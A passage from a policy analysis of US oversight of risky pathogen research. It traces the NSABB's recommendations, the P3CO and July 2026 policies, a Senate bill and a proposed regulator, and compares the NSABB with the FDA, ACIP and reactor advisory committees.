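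The board had not recommended the pause and first discussed it in public five days after the announcement. The Congressional Research Service (2025) attributes the pause to the bird flu debate and the laboratory accidents.

The board initially worried that the pause went too far. On 25 November members voted 20 to 1 for a statement urging the government to clarify which projects it covered and to grant exceptions quickly, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) for that day. About 18 projects were likely to be affected. By 18 December NIH had allowed some MERS studies in mice to resume, according to an article cited by Wolinetz. The board's statement may not have prompted this, because an NIH official had told members at the November meeting, before the vote, that the agency was already considering exceptions for animal studies of MERS and SARS. If it did, this was apparently the fastest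 response the board ever got.

Officials expected the pause to last less than a year. The board would draft recommendations, the National Academies would hold a conference to discuss them, and the board would deliver a final version within six months. The government would then need another three months to produce a policy.

That timetable soon slipped. Nicole Lurie, who ran preparedness at HHS, told the board on 22 October that the government would also hire private firms to assess the risks and benefits, and that the board should consider their findings in its recommendations. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) for that day give August 2015 as the expected date for final recommendations.

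A calculation that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch presented at the meeting gives an idea of why officials wanted a formal assessment. He put the chance of an accidental infection at 0.2 per cent for each year of work in a high-containment laboratory. He then multiplied this by the chance that an infection with a flu-like virus would spread widely, which he put at 5 to 60 per cent:

- **Lower estimate:** 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.
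- **Upper estimate:** 0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012, or slightly more than 1 in 1,000.

These are estimates of the chance that one laboratory would start a pandemic in one year of such research. To estimate the deaths, Lipsitch multiplied the world's population of 7 billion by the share of people who would catch the virus (24 to 38 per cent) and the share of those infected who would die (1 to 60 per cent). The minutes report a result of 2 million to 140 million deaths, but multiplying the figures they list gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion. Both ranges are so wide that the estimate depends mostly on which assumptions one accepts.

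Lipsitch also questioned the usual way of judging benefits, since an experiment can produce useful results and still be a poor use of money. He suggested comparing a research programme that included gain-of-function experiments with one that put the same effort into safer methods. The microbiologist Paul Duprex defended gain-of-function research, telling the board that it had helped with vaccines and surveillance and had not caused a catastrophe.

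The NSABB wrote a framework for the assessment, covering the pathogens, accident scenarios, risks and benefits to study. The company Gryphon Scientific then produced an analysis of about 1,100 pages. The government also commissioned an ethical analysis, the National Academies held two symposia, and the board held six public meetings. The board finished in May 2016, nine months late.

### The 2016 gain-of-function recommendations

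The board concluded that most gain-of-function research did not need new oversight. The exception was a small class it called gain-of-function research of concern, meaning experiments likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It recommended that experts from several fields review proposals for such experiments before the government decided whether to fund them. The board also thought some experiments were too risky for anyone to do, and it asked the government to consider ways to oversee research of concern regardless of who paid for it.

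The White House issued its P3CO guidance on 9 January 2017, less than eight months after the board's vote. It adopted the board's proposal for review before funding and used a two-part test very similar to the board's. It dropped the term "gain of function", which virologists had complained covered much of their ordinary work, and referred instead to enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.

Agencies still had to create their own review procedures. HHS released its framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the funding pause the same day. Officials had expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted 38 months. The new system did not cover research without federal funding.

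In 2014 the government had promised to keep the funding pause until it adopted a new policy. If officials had not acted on the board's report, they would have had to leave the affected research without new funding or break that promise. They also had a deadline, since the Obama administration had 11 days left when the guidance came out. Officials had been under no similar pressure to act on the 2007 framework.

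The board was only partly responsible for review before funding. HHS had already introduced it for some H5N1 experiments in 2013, after the bird flu dispute. The board's main contribution was to recommend a similar review for other pathogens and to define which experiments needed it.

### The 2023 recommendations

Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby criticized the secrecy of the P3CO reviews in *The Washington Post* in February 2019. HHS reviewed proposals before it funded them, when grant applications are confidential, so outsiders could not see the reasons for its decisions. In January 2020, the Trump administration asked the board to look into transparency. After the board's work paused during the pandemic, the White House widened the assignment to cover the P3CO and DURC policies as a whole.

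The board approved its report on 27 January 2023. It found the P3CO definition too narrow, because an experiment could escape review if the resulting pathogen seemed likely to be highly transmissible but not highly virulent, or the reverse. The board recommended including pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or virulent if they could still seriously threaten public health. It also recommended ending the blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance.

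This was partly a correction of the board's own work, since it had recommended the two-part test in 2016.

The board also found that the review process needed to be more open to earn the public's trust. For DURC, it recommended replacing the list of 15 agents with review of any human, animal or plant pathogen research that might have one of the seven effects. A commenter had suggested much the same to the White House a decade earlier.

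In May 2024 the White House science office released a policy that combined the DURC and P3CO systems, with DURC as Category 1 and P3CO research as Category 2. The policy covered many more agents, including more agricultural pathogens, but Category 1 still depended on a list. According to Wolinetz, the policy made department-level review somewhat more independent and improved communication between researchers, universities and agencies. Better communication among those groups does little for members of the public who want to know why HHS approved an experiment. For research without federal money, the policy only encouraged voluntary oversight.

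Wolinetz told the Senate that the policy responded to the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy and to instructions from Congress in a spending law. She did not mention the board's report as a cause. She may have thought its role too obvious to mention, but officials had at least two other reasons to act.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The day before, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace it, as ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* notes. Its replacement, the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, bans federal funding for some research.

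### The delays compared

The times in the table run from the month of the board's report to the month of the government's policy. The reasons for action in the last column are partly inferences from the timing.

| Board's advice | Government policy | Delay | What the government adopted | What it dropped or limited | What prompted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight framework, June 2007 | Federal DURC policy, March 2012 | 57 months | A modified definition of DURC; risk assessment | University review; research outside a list of 15 agents | The bird flu dispute |
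| Oversight framework, June 2007 | Institutional DURC policy, September 2014 | 87 months (99 until it took effect) | Review by scientists and universities | Research outside the same list | The 2012 policy; perhaps laboratory accidents |
| Gain-of-function recommendations, May 2016 | White House P3CO guidance, January 2017 | 8 months | Review before funding; the two-part test | Research without federal money | The funding pause; a change of administration |
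| Gain-of-function recommendations, May 2016 | HHS framework, December 2017 | 19 months | A working review process for HHS funding | Research without federal money | The funding pause |
| Review of both policies, January 2023 | Combined policy, May 2024 | 16 months | One system for both kinds of research; many more agents | Review of any pathogen for DURC | The biodefense strategy and Congress |

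### Did the board shape policy?

The board arguably had long-run influence, because its ideas kept appearing in federal policy, sometimes years later. Wolinetz says that the board's 2007 framework largely served as the basis for both DURC policies. Andrew Hebbeler, a White House official, told the board in October 2014 that the new policies were in keeping with its framework. He had reason to be polite, since he was about to ask the board for help, but the texts of the policies support his claim. Agencies used a version of the board's definition of DURC, and HHS used a test very close to the board's two-part test to decide which proposals needed special review.

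Some of these ideas would probably have reached policy without the board. The seven kinds of experiment, for example, closely follow the Fink committee's list. Officials from the agencies that would write the policies also took part in the board's meetings, so some recommendations may have reflected what those officials already planned to do.

The more sceptical view is that officials used the board's advice only when an outside event or a senior official made them want it. The best evidence is the 57 months that passed before the first DURC policy. The argument for reviewing dual-use research did not become much stronger between 2007 and 2012, but having no policy became more politically damaging. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that many American biosafety and biosecurity rules followed specific events. Policy also came much sooner after the 2016 and 2023 reports, which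 the White House had requested, although three reports are too few to prove a pattern.

Officials also worked on policy between crises. The White House published its draft policy for universities well before the 2014 accidents, and officials spent years negotiating the details. A crisis also didn't guarantee that the government would accept everything the board wanted. In 2016 the board asked the government to consider covering privately funded research, but in 2024 the government was still only encouraging voluntary oversight.

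The two views are mostly about different questions. The board had a good deal of influence over the policies' content, but other people and events largely determined when the policies appeared and how much research they covered. Officials who suddenly need a policy can still borrow from an old report.

But the delay mattered, because the 2012 policy covered experiments like the two bird flu projects. If the government had adopted a similar policy soon after the board's 2007 report, NIH would probably have had to examine both projects for misuse before the scientists produced their results. It might well have let them continue, since the DURC policy was never meant to stop experiments. But the agency and the researchers could have agreed in advance on how to handle a dangerous result, instead of leaving the board to deal with two finished manuscripts.

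## Who decides about risky pathogen research now?

When the federal government pays for an experiment, the funding agency decides whether it goes ahead. Under a policy dated 20 July 2026, the agency must first get advice from a new review body. As of early October, that body was not yet known to exist. Federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remains suspended until the new system is running. A Senate bill would move the decision from the funding agencies to an independent board, and a group that includes a former NSABB chair has proposed moving it to a new regulatory agency.

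### Review under P3CO

Under P3CO, the funding agency, usually an NIH institute, also made the final decision. If its staff recognised that a proposal was likely to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen, they referred it to an HHS committee. The committee weighed the risks and benefits and advised the agency, which could then fund the work, ask for changes or refuse.

HHS appears to have reviewed only three proposals under its P3CO framework by early 2023. The framework's narrow two-part test probably excluded some experiments. Others may never have reached the review committee because the funder's own staff decided which proposals to refer.

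In mid-2016, during the funding pause and before P3CO existed, an informal committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The problem was that these scientists worked for the agency that would pay for the research. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, members discussed whether the project needed stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions and let it through. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group and its headline is damning, and a fuller review might have cleared the project too.

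The rules of P3CO were public, and the record of U.S. *Senate Hearing 118-376* includes the HHS framework. Outsiders learned much less about individual reviews, as Lipsitch and Inglesby complained in 2019. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership*, made a similar complaint about federal oversight in general. They also thought that agencies had a real or apparent conflict of interest when they led the oversight of research they supported.

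### What the July 2026 policy bans

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. It suspended risky pathogen research and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, according to Renz's *Gain-of-Function Is Back*, a blog post critical of the order. The replacement was due in early September 2025, but the government released it on 28 July 2026, more than ten months late. The suspension continues until agencies set up the new reviews and issue their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

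U.S. government policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Such research could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily. A second class, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers experiments that "could potentially" have such an outcome. Agencies may fund these only after a single federal panel, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), has checked that they don't belong in the banned class.

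Commentators disagree about how much research the ban will stop. Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as reconstructing the 1918 flu virus. Renz argues that the government has built a licensing system that will let the research continue.

Wain-Hobson is probably right about an experiment that openly aims at one of the seven outcomes, because the policy gives the ITPRB no power to grant exceptions. Renz has a better case where the outcome is uncertain. Competent reviewers could disagree about whether a risk is "substantial", and according to a footnote, they should weigh the possible benefits for drugs and vaccines against the harm. A reviewer could therefore decide that one experiment is "dangerous" in the policy's sense but that an equally risky, more useful one is not.

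Whoever applies the definition has a good deal of power. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt explicit criteria and make their decisions transparently.

### How a proposal reaches a decision

Suppose a virologist wants NIH money for an experiment that might change which animals a virus can infect.

1. She decides whether the project falls into either class and attests to her answer in writing. If it might, she and a review committee at her university complete an initial analysis of risks and benefits before she applies.
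2. The university committee must have at least five members who know enough biology to judge the work and have no stake in it. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate, under penalty of law.
3. NIH checks her attestation. If it is considering the project for funding, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and sends both to the ITPRB.
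4. The ITPRB makes a recommendation to NIH within 90 days "to the extent practicable". In a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security, an agency head can request a review within 30 days.
5. NIH decides. If it funds the project, she must follow the risk plan as a condition of the grant, and the university committee checks on her at least once a year.

If the work turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research after all, the researcher has to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and universities that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

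Like the NSABB, the ITPRB only makes recommendations, and the policy does not explain what happens when an agency disagrees with them. But referral is mandatory, as it is for some advisory committees in other fields, so NIH can't fund the virologist's experiment until the ITPRB has reviewed it. This gives the agencies a reason to keep the panel working, because an idle ITPRB would block every proposal in the second class. NIH could leave the NSABB idle for years without delaying any grants.

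The first step is the weak point, because if the virologist attests that her project is harmless and NIH agrees, the ITPRB will normally never examine it. The panel may audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of these negative attestations each year to catch mistakes and lies, but the policy sets no minimum. Even at the full rate, a laboratory that gave a false answer on three proposals would have a 42 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of escaping audit on all three.

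The ITPRB must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out anything secret or commercially confidential. This is more than P3CO offered. But the policy does not require agencies to publish their replies, so an outsider who read that the panel had opposed a project might have to search for the grant to find out whether the agency funded it anyway.

The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, but it doesn't require this or provide a body for editors to consult. A journal that received another pair of bird flu papers would still have to decide whom to ask.

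### The ITPRB's independence and the NSABB's absence

The ITPRB may be less independent than its name suggests. The agencies that set it up also fund the research, and its members can include government officials. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and together they must cover fields including molecular biology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. But the policy does not specify the number of members, the length of their terms or who appoints them, and it does not protect them from dismissal. The ITPRB will write its own charter, procedures and criteria, so it could still resolve some of these problems.

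The agencies have until 18 October 2026 to establish the panel. As of early October, no charter or list of members was known.

The policy does not mention the NSABB, even though Congress gave the board a standing duty to advise on oversight of dual-use research. The White House science office is to review the policy at least every four years, in consultation with federal departments and agencies. It will also convene officials from different agencies to monitor developments involving both biology and AI. This monitoring overlaps with the assignment the NSABB received in November 2024 and has not reported on. The policy mostly does not regulate purely computational research, so the board's advice on that subject could still be useful if NIH called a meeting.

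Officials could appoint NSABB members to the ITPRB, but the new system can run without the board ever meeting.

### A board with a veto

The *Risky Research Review Act* (S. 854), which U.S. Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced in March 2025, would make expert review binding. It would create an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, and no other agency could fund high-risk life sciences research without the board's approval. The bill defines high-risk research as gain-of-function research on certain dangerous pathogens, or dual-use research of concern that involves them.

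The president would appoint the board's nine members: a scientist as executive director, five other life scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. The executive director would need Senate confirmation. None of the members could have been a federal employee in the previous three years. No more than four at a time could have worked for any of five agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The president could remove members only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and would have to explain the removal to Congress within ten days.

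Scientists who do high-risk research could serve on the board, but the bill treats their work as a potential conflict of interest. The Office of Government Ethics would examine it, and the member might have to stay out of a decision or leave the board.

Agencies would have to notify the board 30 days before every life sciences award, including those they considered harmless, and the board could review any of them. For high-risk research, it would have 120 days to decide by majority vote, and it could set minimum safety and security conditions. An agency that disagreed could ask for a meeting, but the decision would still be binding.

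If the board missed its 120-day deadline, the agency would still have to wait. In an emergency, however, an agency that had heard nothing after 15 days could fund the work temporarily.

The bill authorizes $30 million a year and allows up to 25 staff besides the executive director. The NSABB's resources are tiny by comparison.

The bill would ban funding without the board's approval starting 180 days after it became law, but the section that lets the board approve anything would take effect only after 270 days. For up to 90 days, agencies could therefore fund no new high-risk research, even in an emergency. The board would also have to report annually on each of its decisions, but the first report is due 360 days after it sets up an optional panel of scientific advisers, so a board that never set up the panel might never have to submit a report.

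A Senate committee sent the bill to the full Senate without changes on 17 September 2025. No later vote is known, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. House members introduced a similar bill, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

An earlier version of the bill cleared the same Senate committee by 8 votes to 1 in 2024, according to *Historic Biosafety Law Advances with Strong Bipartisan Support!* by Biosafety Now, a campaign group. Jay Bhattacharya, then on the group's board, welcomed the bill because scientists would "no longer have carte blanche to regulate themselves". As NIH director, he later announced the July 2026 policy, which leaves the final decision with agencies such as his own. He may have thought this was the most the administration could do quickly, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would take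 legislation.

### A new regulatory agency

Snyder and colleagues published their plan in January 2025, before the executive order. Gerald Parker, Levinson's predecessor as NSABB chair, was one of its five authors. The group proposed an "independent bioresponsibility authority" that would report to the president and be separate from every agency that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. They compared it to the regulators of air travel and nuclear power.

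The Senate bill covers only federal grants and contracts, but the proposed authority would regulate research whoever funds it. It would also take over the select agent programme and the permits for importing pathogens, and would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. By one count, at least eight federal programmes share the main work of biosafety and biosecurity oversight, and none is clearly in charge.

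A panel inside the authority would review all proposed work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Universities would review most other dual-use research of concern and report their decisions to the authority, which could overrule them only in extreme circumstances. This would save the central panel's time for the most dangerous work, but universities would be judging their own projects, which is a common objection to local review.

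The authority would treat most violations as chances to learn and reserve immediate penalties for intentional or reckless ones. Institutions could appeal its decisions to a separate board that included outside experts. The authority would also publish as much of its reasoning as privacy and security allowed.

The table compares the four arrangements as they apply to experiments that might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

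| | P3CO | July 2026 policy | Senate bill | Proposed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | HHS committee | ITPRB | Nine-member board | Panel inside the authority |
| Who decides | Funding agency | Funding agency | The board | The authority |
| Research without federal money | Not covered | Federally funded institutions must report it | Not covered | Covered |
| Public information | The rules, but little about individual reviews | Annual report on recommendations | Annual report on decisions, with the gap described above | Rules and as much of the reasoning as possible |
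| Status in early October 2026 | Replaced | ITPRB due by 18 October | Awaiting a Senate vote | Proposal only |

### Objections to binding boards

The usual objection to an approval board is that its paperwork would hold up useful research. Richard Ebright, who supported the 2024 bill, estimated that its definitions covered less than 0.1 per cent of biomedical research. But the burden would fall unevenly. The 2025 bill's list of pathogens includes two large groups of coronaviruses and most influenza A viruses apart from seasonal strains, so some laboratories could need approval repeatedly. The 30-day notice would also apply to every life sciences award, including those for research outside the definitions.

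A related worry is that the United States would fall behind other countries. Snyder and colleagues reply that Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom have stronger, more unified rules and research productivity that rivals or exceeds America's. This is good evidence that strict oversight and strong science can coexist, but weaker evidence for a board like the one proposed in the Senate, because a country can have unified rules without having a nine-member board vote on each risky grant.

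A board could also be too cautious, because people would blame it for approving an experiment that caused an outbreak, but few would hear about a vaccine that its refusals had delayed. To counter this, the bill requires members to consider the expected benefits and whether a safer method could achieve them. Funding agencies arguably have the opposite bias, since they exist to support research and have often already funded the applicants. P3CO left very little record of its decisions, so it is hard to know which bias is worse.

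Mistakes would be harder to correct than in an advisory system. An official can ignore bad advice, but under the Senate bill the only appeal is a meeting with the board that made the decision. The appeal board that Snyder and colleagues propose would make mistakes easier to correct. They also admit that regulations change slowly and that there is little evidence on whether many current safety requirements work. The board in the Senate bill could at least add pathogens and types of research to its remit by majority vote, without waiting for Congress.

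Binding power would also give people more reason to fight over the seats. One president could appoint all nine members of the Senate's board, and bad appointments would lead to bad decisions as well as bad advice. The limits on removal and the confirmation of the director offer some protection, considerably more than the NSABB has, but a president could still fill vacancies with sympathetic scientists.

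Even a well-run board would miss research outside its reach. In August 2026 the molecular biologist Alina Chan called in *The New York Times* for a binding standard "set and enforced by someone other than the researchers" and the agencies that fund them. The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research* reports her count of at least 53 maximum-containment laboratories in 22 countries, up from at least 13 in 1999. Chan was especially worried about privately funded or foreign research. The authority that Snyder and colleagues propose could oversee private research in the United States, but it could not stop a foreign government from funding an experiment in its own laboratory.

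American funders have some influence abroad. The July policy bans support for research in countries of concern and restricts it in other countries where safety oversight is weak. The head of the funding agency judges whether a country's oversight is good enough, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

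## What makes other advisory committees hard to ignore?

Some American committees that can only advise seem to have much more influence over decisions than the NSABB. Their main advantage is that they have a role in decisions officials have to make anyway, such as whether to license a reactor or how to set a vaccine schedule. This section compares four of these committees with the NSABB on five features: whether officials must refer cases to the committee, whether anyone faces a deadline, whether the advice is public, whether officials must reply in writing, and whether members are protected from removal.

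### How often the FDA follows its drug committees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Before deciding, it can ask a committee of outside experts a question, and they usually vote on it in public. The agency does not have to follow the vote.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA followed 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared with its later actions, or 88 per cent. Other samples give similar figures. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and finds that the FDA went against its advisers 22 per cent of the time. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee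 Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports 85 per cent agreement across 88 meetings.

For votes on whether to approve a new drug, the figures depend on how long one waits before counting.

| Committee's vote | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

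The last column leaves out eight votes that the committees later replaced with a second vote on the same drug.

After one year, the FDA disagreed with its committees about 30 drugs, and it had held back 22 that the committees supported. By November 2022 there were 25 disagreements, and the FDA had approved 20 drugs that the committees opposed. This probably explains why Zhang and colleagues, who followed decisions for only a year, found that the FDA tended to be stricter than its advisers. RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* notes that 48 of the stricter decisions they found concerned new products, 29 of which later won approval.

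Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, which is long enough for a company to run another trial. The 67 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that the FDA immediately overruled a third of negative votes. But the FDA seldom asked the committee to look at the new evidence. It held second votes on only eight drugs, six of which the committee had first rejected, and approved all eight after the committee voted in favour.

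Openly overruling a committee can harm an agency. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it, and the criticism damaged the agency's reputation. The committee had answered a narrow question in public, so everyone could see that the FDA had gone against its advice.

The agency can avoid that problem by not consulting a committee. Federal drug law requires it either to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee before approval or to explain in writing why it did not. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, the share of approved drugs that went to a committee fell from 55 per cent in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, accuses the FDA of abusing its discretion and calls on Congress to limit that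 discretion. Whether or not "abuse" is fair, the requirement to explain has clearly done little to make the FDA consult its committees.

Once a committee has given its advice, the law requires the responsible official to tell the people affected within 90 days what the decision is, or why there isn't one yet. The official must also document the reasons for the final decision. Officials have no similar duty to respond to advice from the NSABB.

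### Mandatory review of reactors and gene therapy

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants. Congress wrote the committee's job into the Atomic Energy Act. According to NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee must advise on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. The Act also requires the committee to report on each application to build or operate a power reactor. The report, except for any classified material, becomes part of the application's public record.

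The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can license a reactor that its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards considers unsafe, but it can't skip the committee's review. The committee's objections would also be on file before the commission decided, and the reactor's opponents could find them.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to "the minimum necessary" for its statutory duties, and to focus the committee's reviews of permits and licences on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (Executive Order 14300, Federal Register, 2025). The administration wanted faster licensing but left the mandatory review in place, because only Congress could remove it. It could still narrow the review and give the committee fewer people to do it, since a short report on a single unusual component might satisfy the Act.

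NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee once held a similar position, though not by statute. NIH published its first guidelines on gene splicing in 1976, and institutions that took NIH money for such work had to follow them. The committee could only make recommendations, but certain experiments could not start until it had reviewed them and the NIH director had then approved them. These came to include human gene transfer, in which researchers put engineered genetic material into patients.

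NIH loosened this tie in stages. In 1995 it agreed that the FDA would take over reviewing gene therapy proposals, and that the FDA and the committee would jointly choose which ones deserved public discussion, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). The following year the NIH director proposed abolishing the committee and giving up all of NIH's approval responsibilities for human gene transfer to the FDA, which already had the legal authority. The committee survived, but from 1997 it could only advise, and the FDA alone approved the experiments.

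The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee could still pick proposals for public review. In 2014 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, objected to a "self-perpetuating body" that both selected the cases and reviewed them. It recommended that the NIH director select them instead, in consultation with local review boards. In April 2019 NIH amended its guidelines so that researchers no longer had to submit gene transfer proposals to the committee. NIH also renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) and changed its role to advising the director on emerging biotechnologies in general (NIH 2019).

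NIH had a reasonable case for most of this, since two agencies were reviewing the same experiments and one had clear legal power over them. But the committee ended up with much the same remit as the NSABB. According to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, NExTRAC's members learned that their meeting with the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, would be their last. They had presented two years of work on community engagement to him at that meeting, and he had praised it.

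The two histories differ mainly in who made review mandatory. NIH had written the requirement into its own guidelines and could remove it, while the NRC and the president had to work around an Act of Congress. The ITPRB, the new panel for gain-of-function proposals, is closer to the recombinant DNA committee in this respect, because its mandatory referral comes from an executive policy that a later administration could withdraw.

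### Vaccine advice that affects who pays

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the CDC on who should get which vaccines. The CDC director can decline to adopt a recommendation, but several laws tie funding and insurance coverage to the committee's advice. Most private health plans must cover a vaccine at no cost to the patient if an ACIP recommendation is in effect. Medicaid, veterans' health benefits and a programme that buys vaccines for children also depend on its recommendations.

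In May 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, did not consult ACIP before ordering the CDC to stop recommending Covid vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 of the committee's members, and two days later he began appointing new ones. In January 2026 the CDC cut its routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, again without consulting the committee, even though Kennedy had by then chosen its members himself.

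The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, granted much of what they wanted while the case continues. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Murphy (2026) concluded that the CDC must at least consider ACIP's recommendations before it changes the schedule. Congress had named the committee in several coverage laws, and he reasoned that those references would be pointless if the director could act entirely without it. He left open whether the director must follow the advice.

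He also found that the new committee probably broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rule on fair balance. Only six of its 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, even on a generous reading. Many of the others were experts in other fields, such as cardiology or emergency medicine. The order suspended the January schedule, 13 of Kennedy's appointments and all the votes of the reconstituted committee, according to AAI's *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026).

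The government had argued that a court could not review the schedule because it was only a set of recommendations. Murphy disagreed because the schedule affects what insurers must pay for and whether doctors are shielded from lawsuits. The same reasoning would not help the NSABB much. If the White House changed its policy on dual-use research without consulting the board, a university that objected could not point to a law requiring anyone to consider the board's advice. It would have a better chance of challenging an unbalanced set of appointments, since the rule on fair balance covers the NSABB too.

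ACIP's legal role has also made the dispute more harmful. The 17 dismissed members did not get their seats back. Without the 13 suspended members, the committee lacks a quorum, and it has not met since the ruling. According to the blogger Jaxen, in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, it had cancelled three meetings by mid-November 2026, and its next was due on 24 to 26 February 2027.

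Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, argued for the government that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". That is an exaggeration, but some patients are already affected. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man who had to pay $40 for it and said his insurer's reason was the lack of an ACIP recommendation. If the committee does not recommend the vaccine until early 2027, many plans may not have to cover it until January 2029, although insurers can choose to cover it earlier.

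The government has appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026), its lawyer said at a hearing on 6 October that the secretary needed to be able to rebuild the committee, and that a court might block any new members too. David Barron, the appeals court's chief judge, complained that Murphy had not explained in the order why blocking the appointees was legally justified. The court may therefore restore them and leave in place the part of the ruling that requires the CDC to consult.

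### Removing the advisers

ACIP's members had a strong legal role but hardly any protection against removal. Kennedy removed all of them in a day, and the courts took nine months to respond. Even then, the courts only suspended the replacements. An official who mainly wants to get rid of particular advisers can accept that result.

Fixed terms alone don't protect members from removal. In April 2026 the Trump administration removed members of the National Science Board, who have six-year terms under federal law. The parallel is imperfect because that board sets policy for the National Science Foundation as well as giving advice, which gives a president more reason to want control of it. But if fixed terms did not protect members who set policy, they would probably do little for the NSABB, where NIH replaced nearly half the members at once in 2014.

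A stronger rule would let officials remove members only for specified causes, as the Senate bill on risky research would for its proposed board. Officials could still leave seats empty or call no meetings. The National Vaccine Advisory Committee, another HHS panel, last met in 2024, and Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported in August that the secretary was looking for people to serve on it. Protection from removal matters most when officials are required to consult the committee.

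### The NSABB compared with the four committees

The table describes the recombinant DNA committee as it was before 1995, when its review was still tied to approval.

| Committee | Mandatory referral | Deadline for officials | Public advice | Written reply | Protection from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB | No | None | Yes | Not required | None beyond its terms of up to four years |
| FDA drug committees | No, but the FDA must explain why it did not refer a new drug | 90 days to decide or explain | Yes | Reasons for the decision | No special protection |
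| Reactor safeguards | Yes, by statute | None in the licensing provisions | Yes | Not required by the licensing provisions | Four-year terms, but no limit on removal |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, under NIH's guidelines | None known | Yes | The NIH director had to approve or refuse | No special protection |
| ACIP | The CDC must at least consider its advice, under the 2026 ruling | None in the coverage laws | Yes | CDC procedures require a record of adoption or rejection | None in practice |

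All five committees give their advice in public, so publicity cannot explain why some are harder to ignore. They differ in how easily the public can check whether the government followed the advice. An FDA committee votes on whether the agency should approve a drug, and a reader can compare the vote with the agency's decision in a minute. The NSABB tends to produce long policy reports, and officials adopt parts of them a year or more later in different words. A written reply to each recommendation would help more with the NSABB than with the FDA, because it would show which parts the government had rejected and which it had not yet acted on.

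There is less evidence that deadlines make a committee hard to ignore. The FDA has a 90-day deadline, but a company with a great deal of money at stake is also pressing it for an answer, and that may matter more. Usually nobody is waiting for the NSABB's policy advice. The exception was the 2014 funding pause, when researchers were waiting for a new policy and the White House acted on the board's report in eight months.

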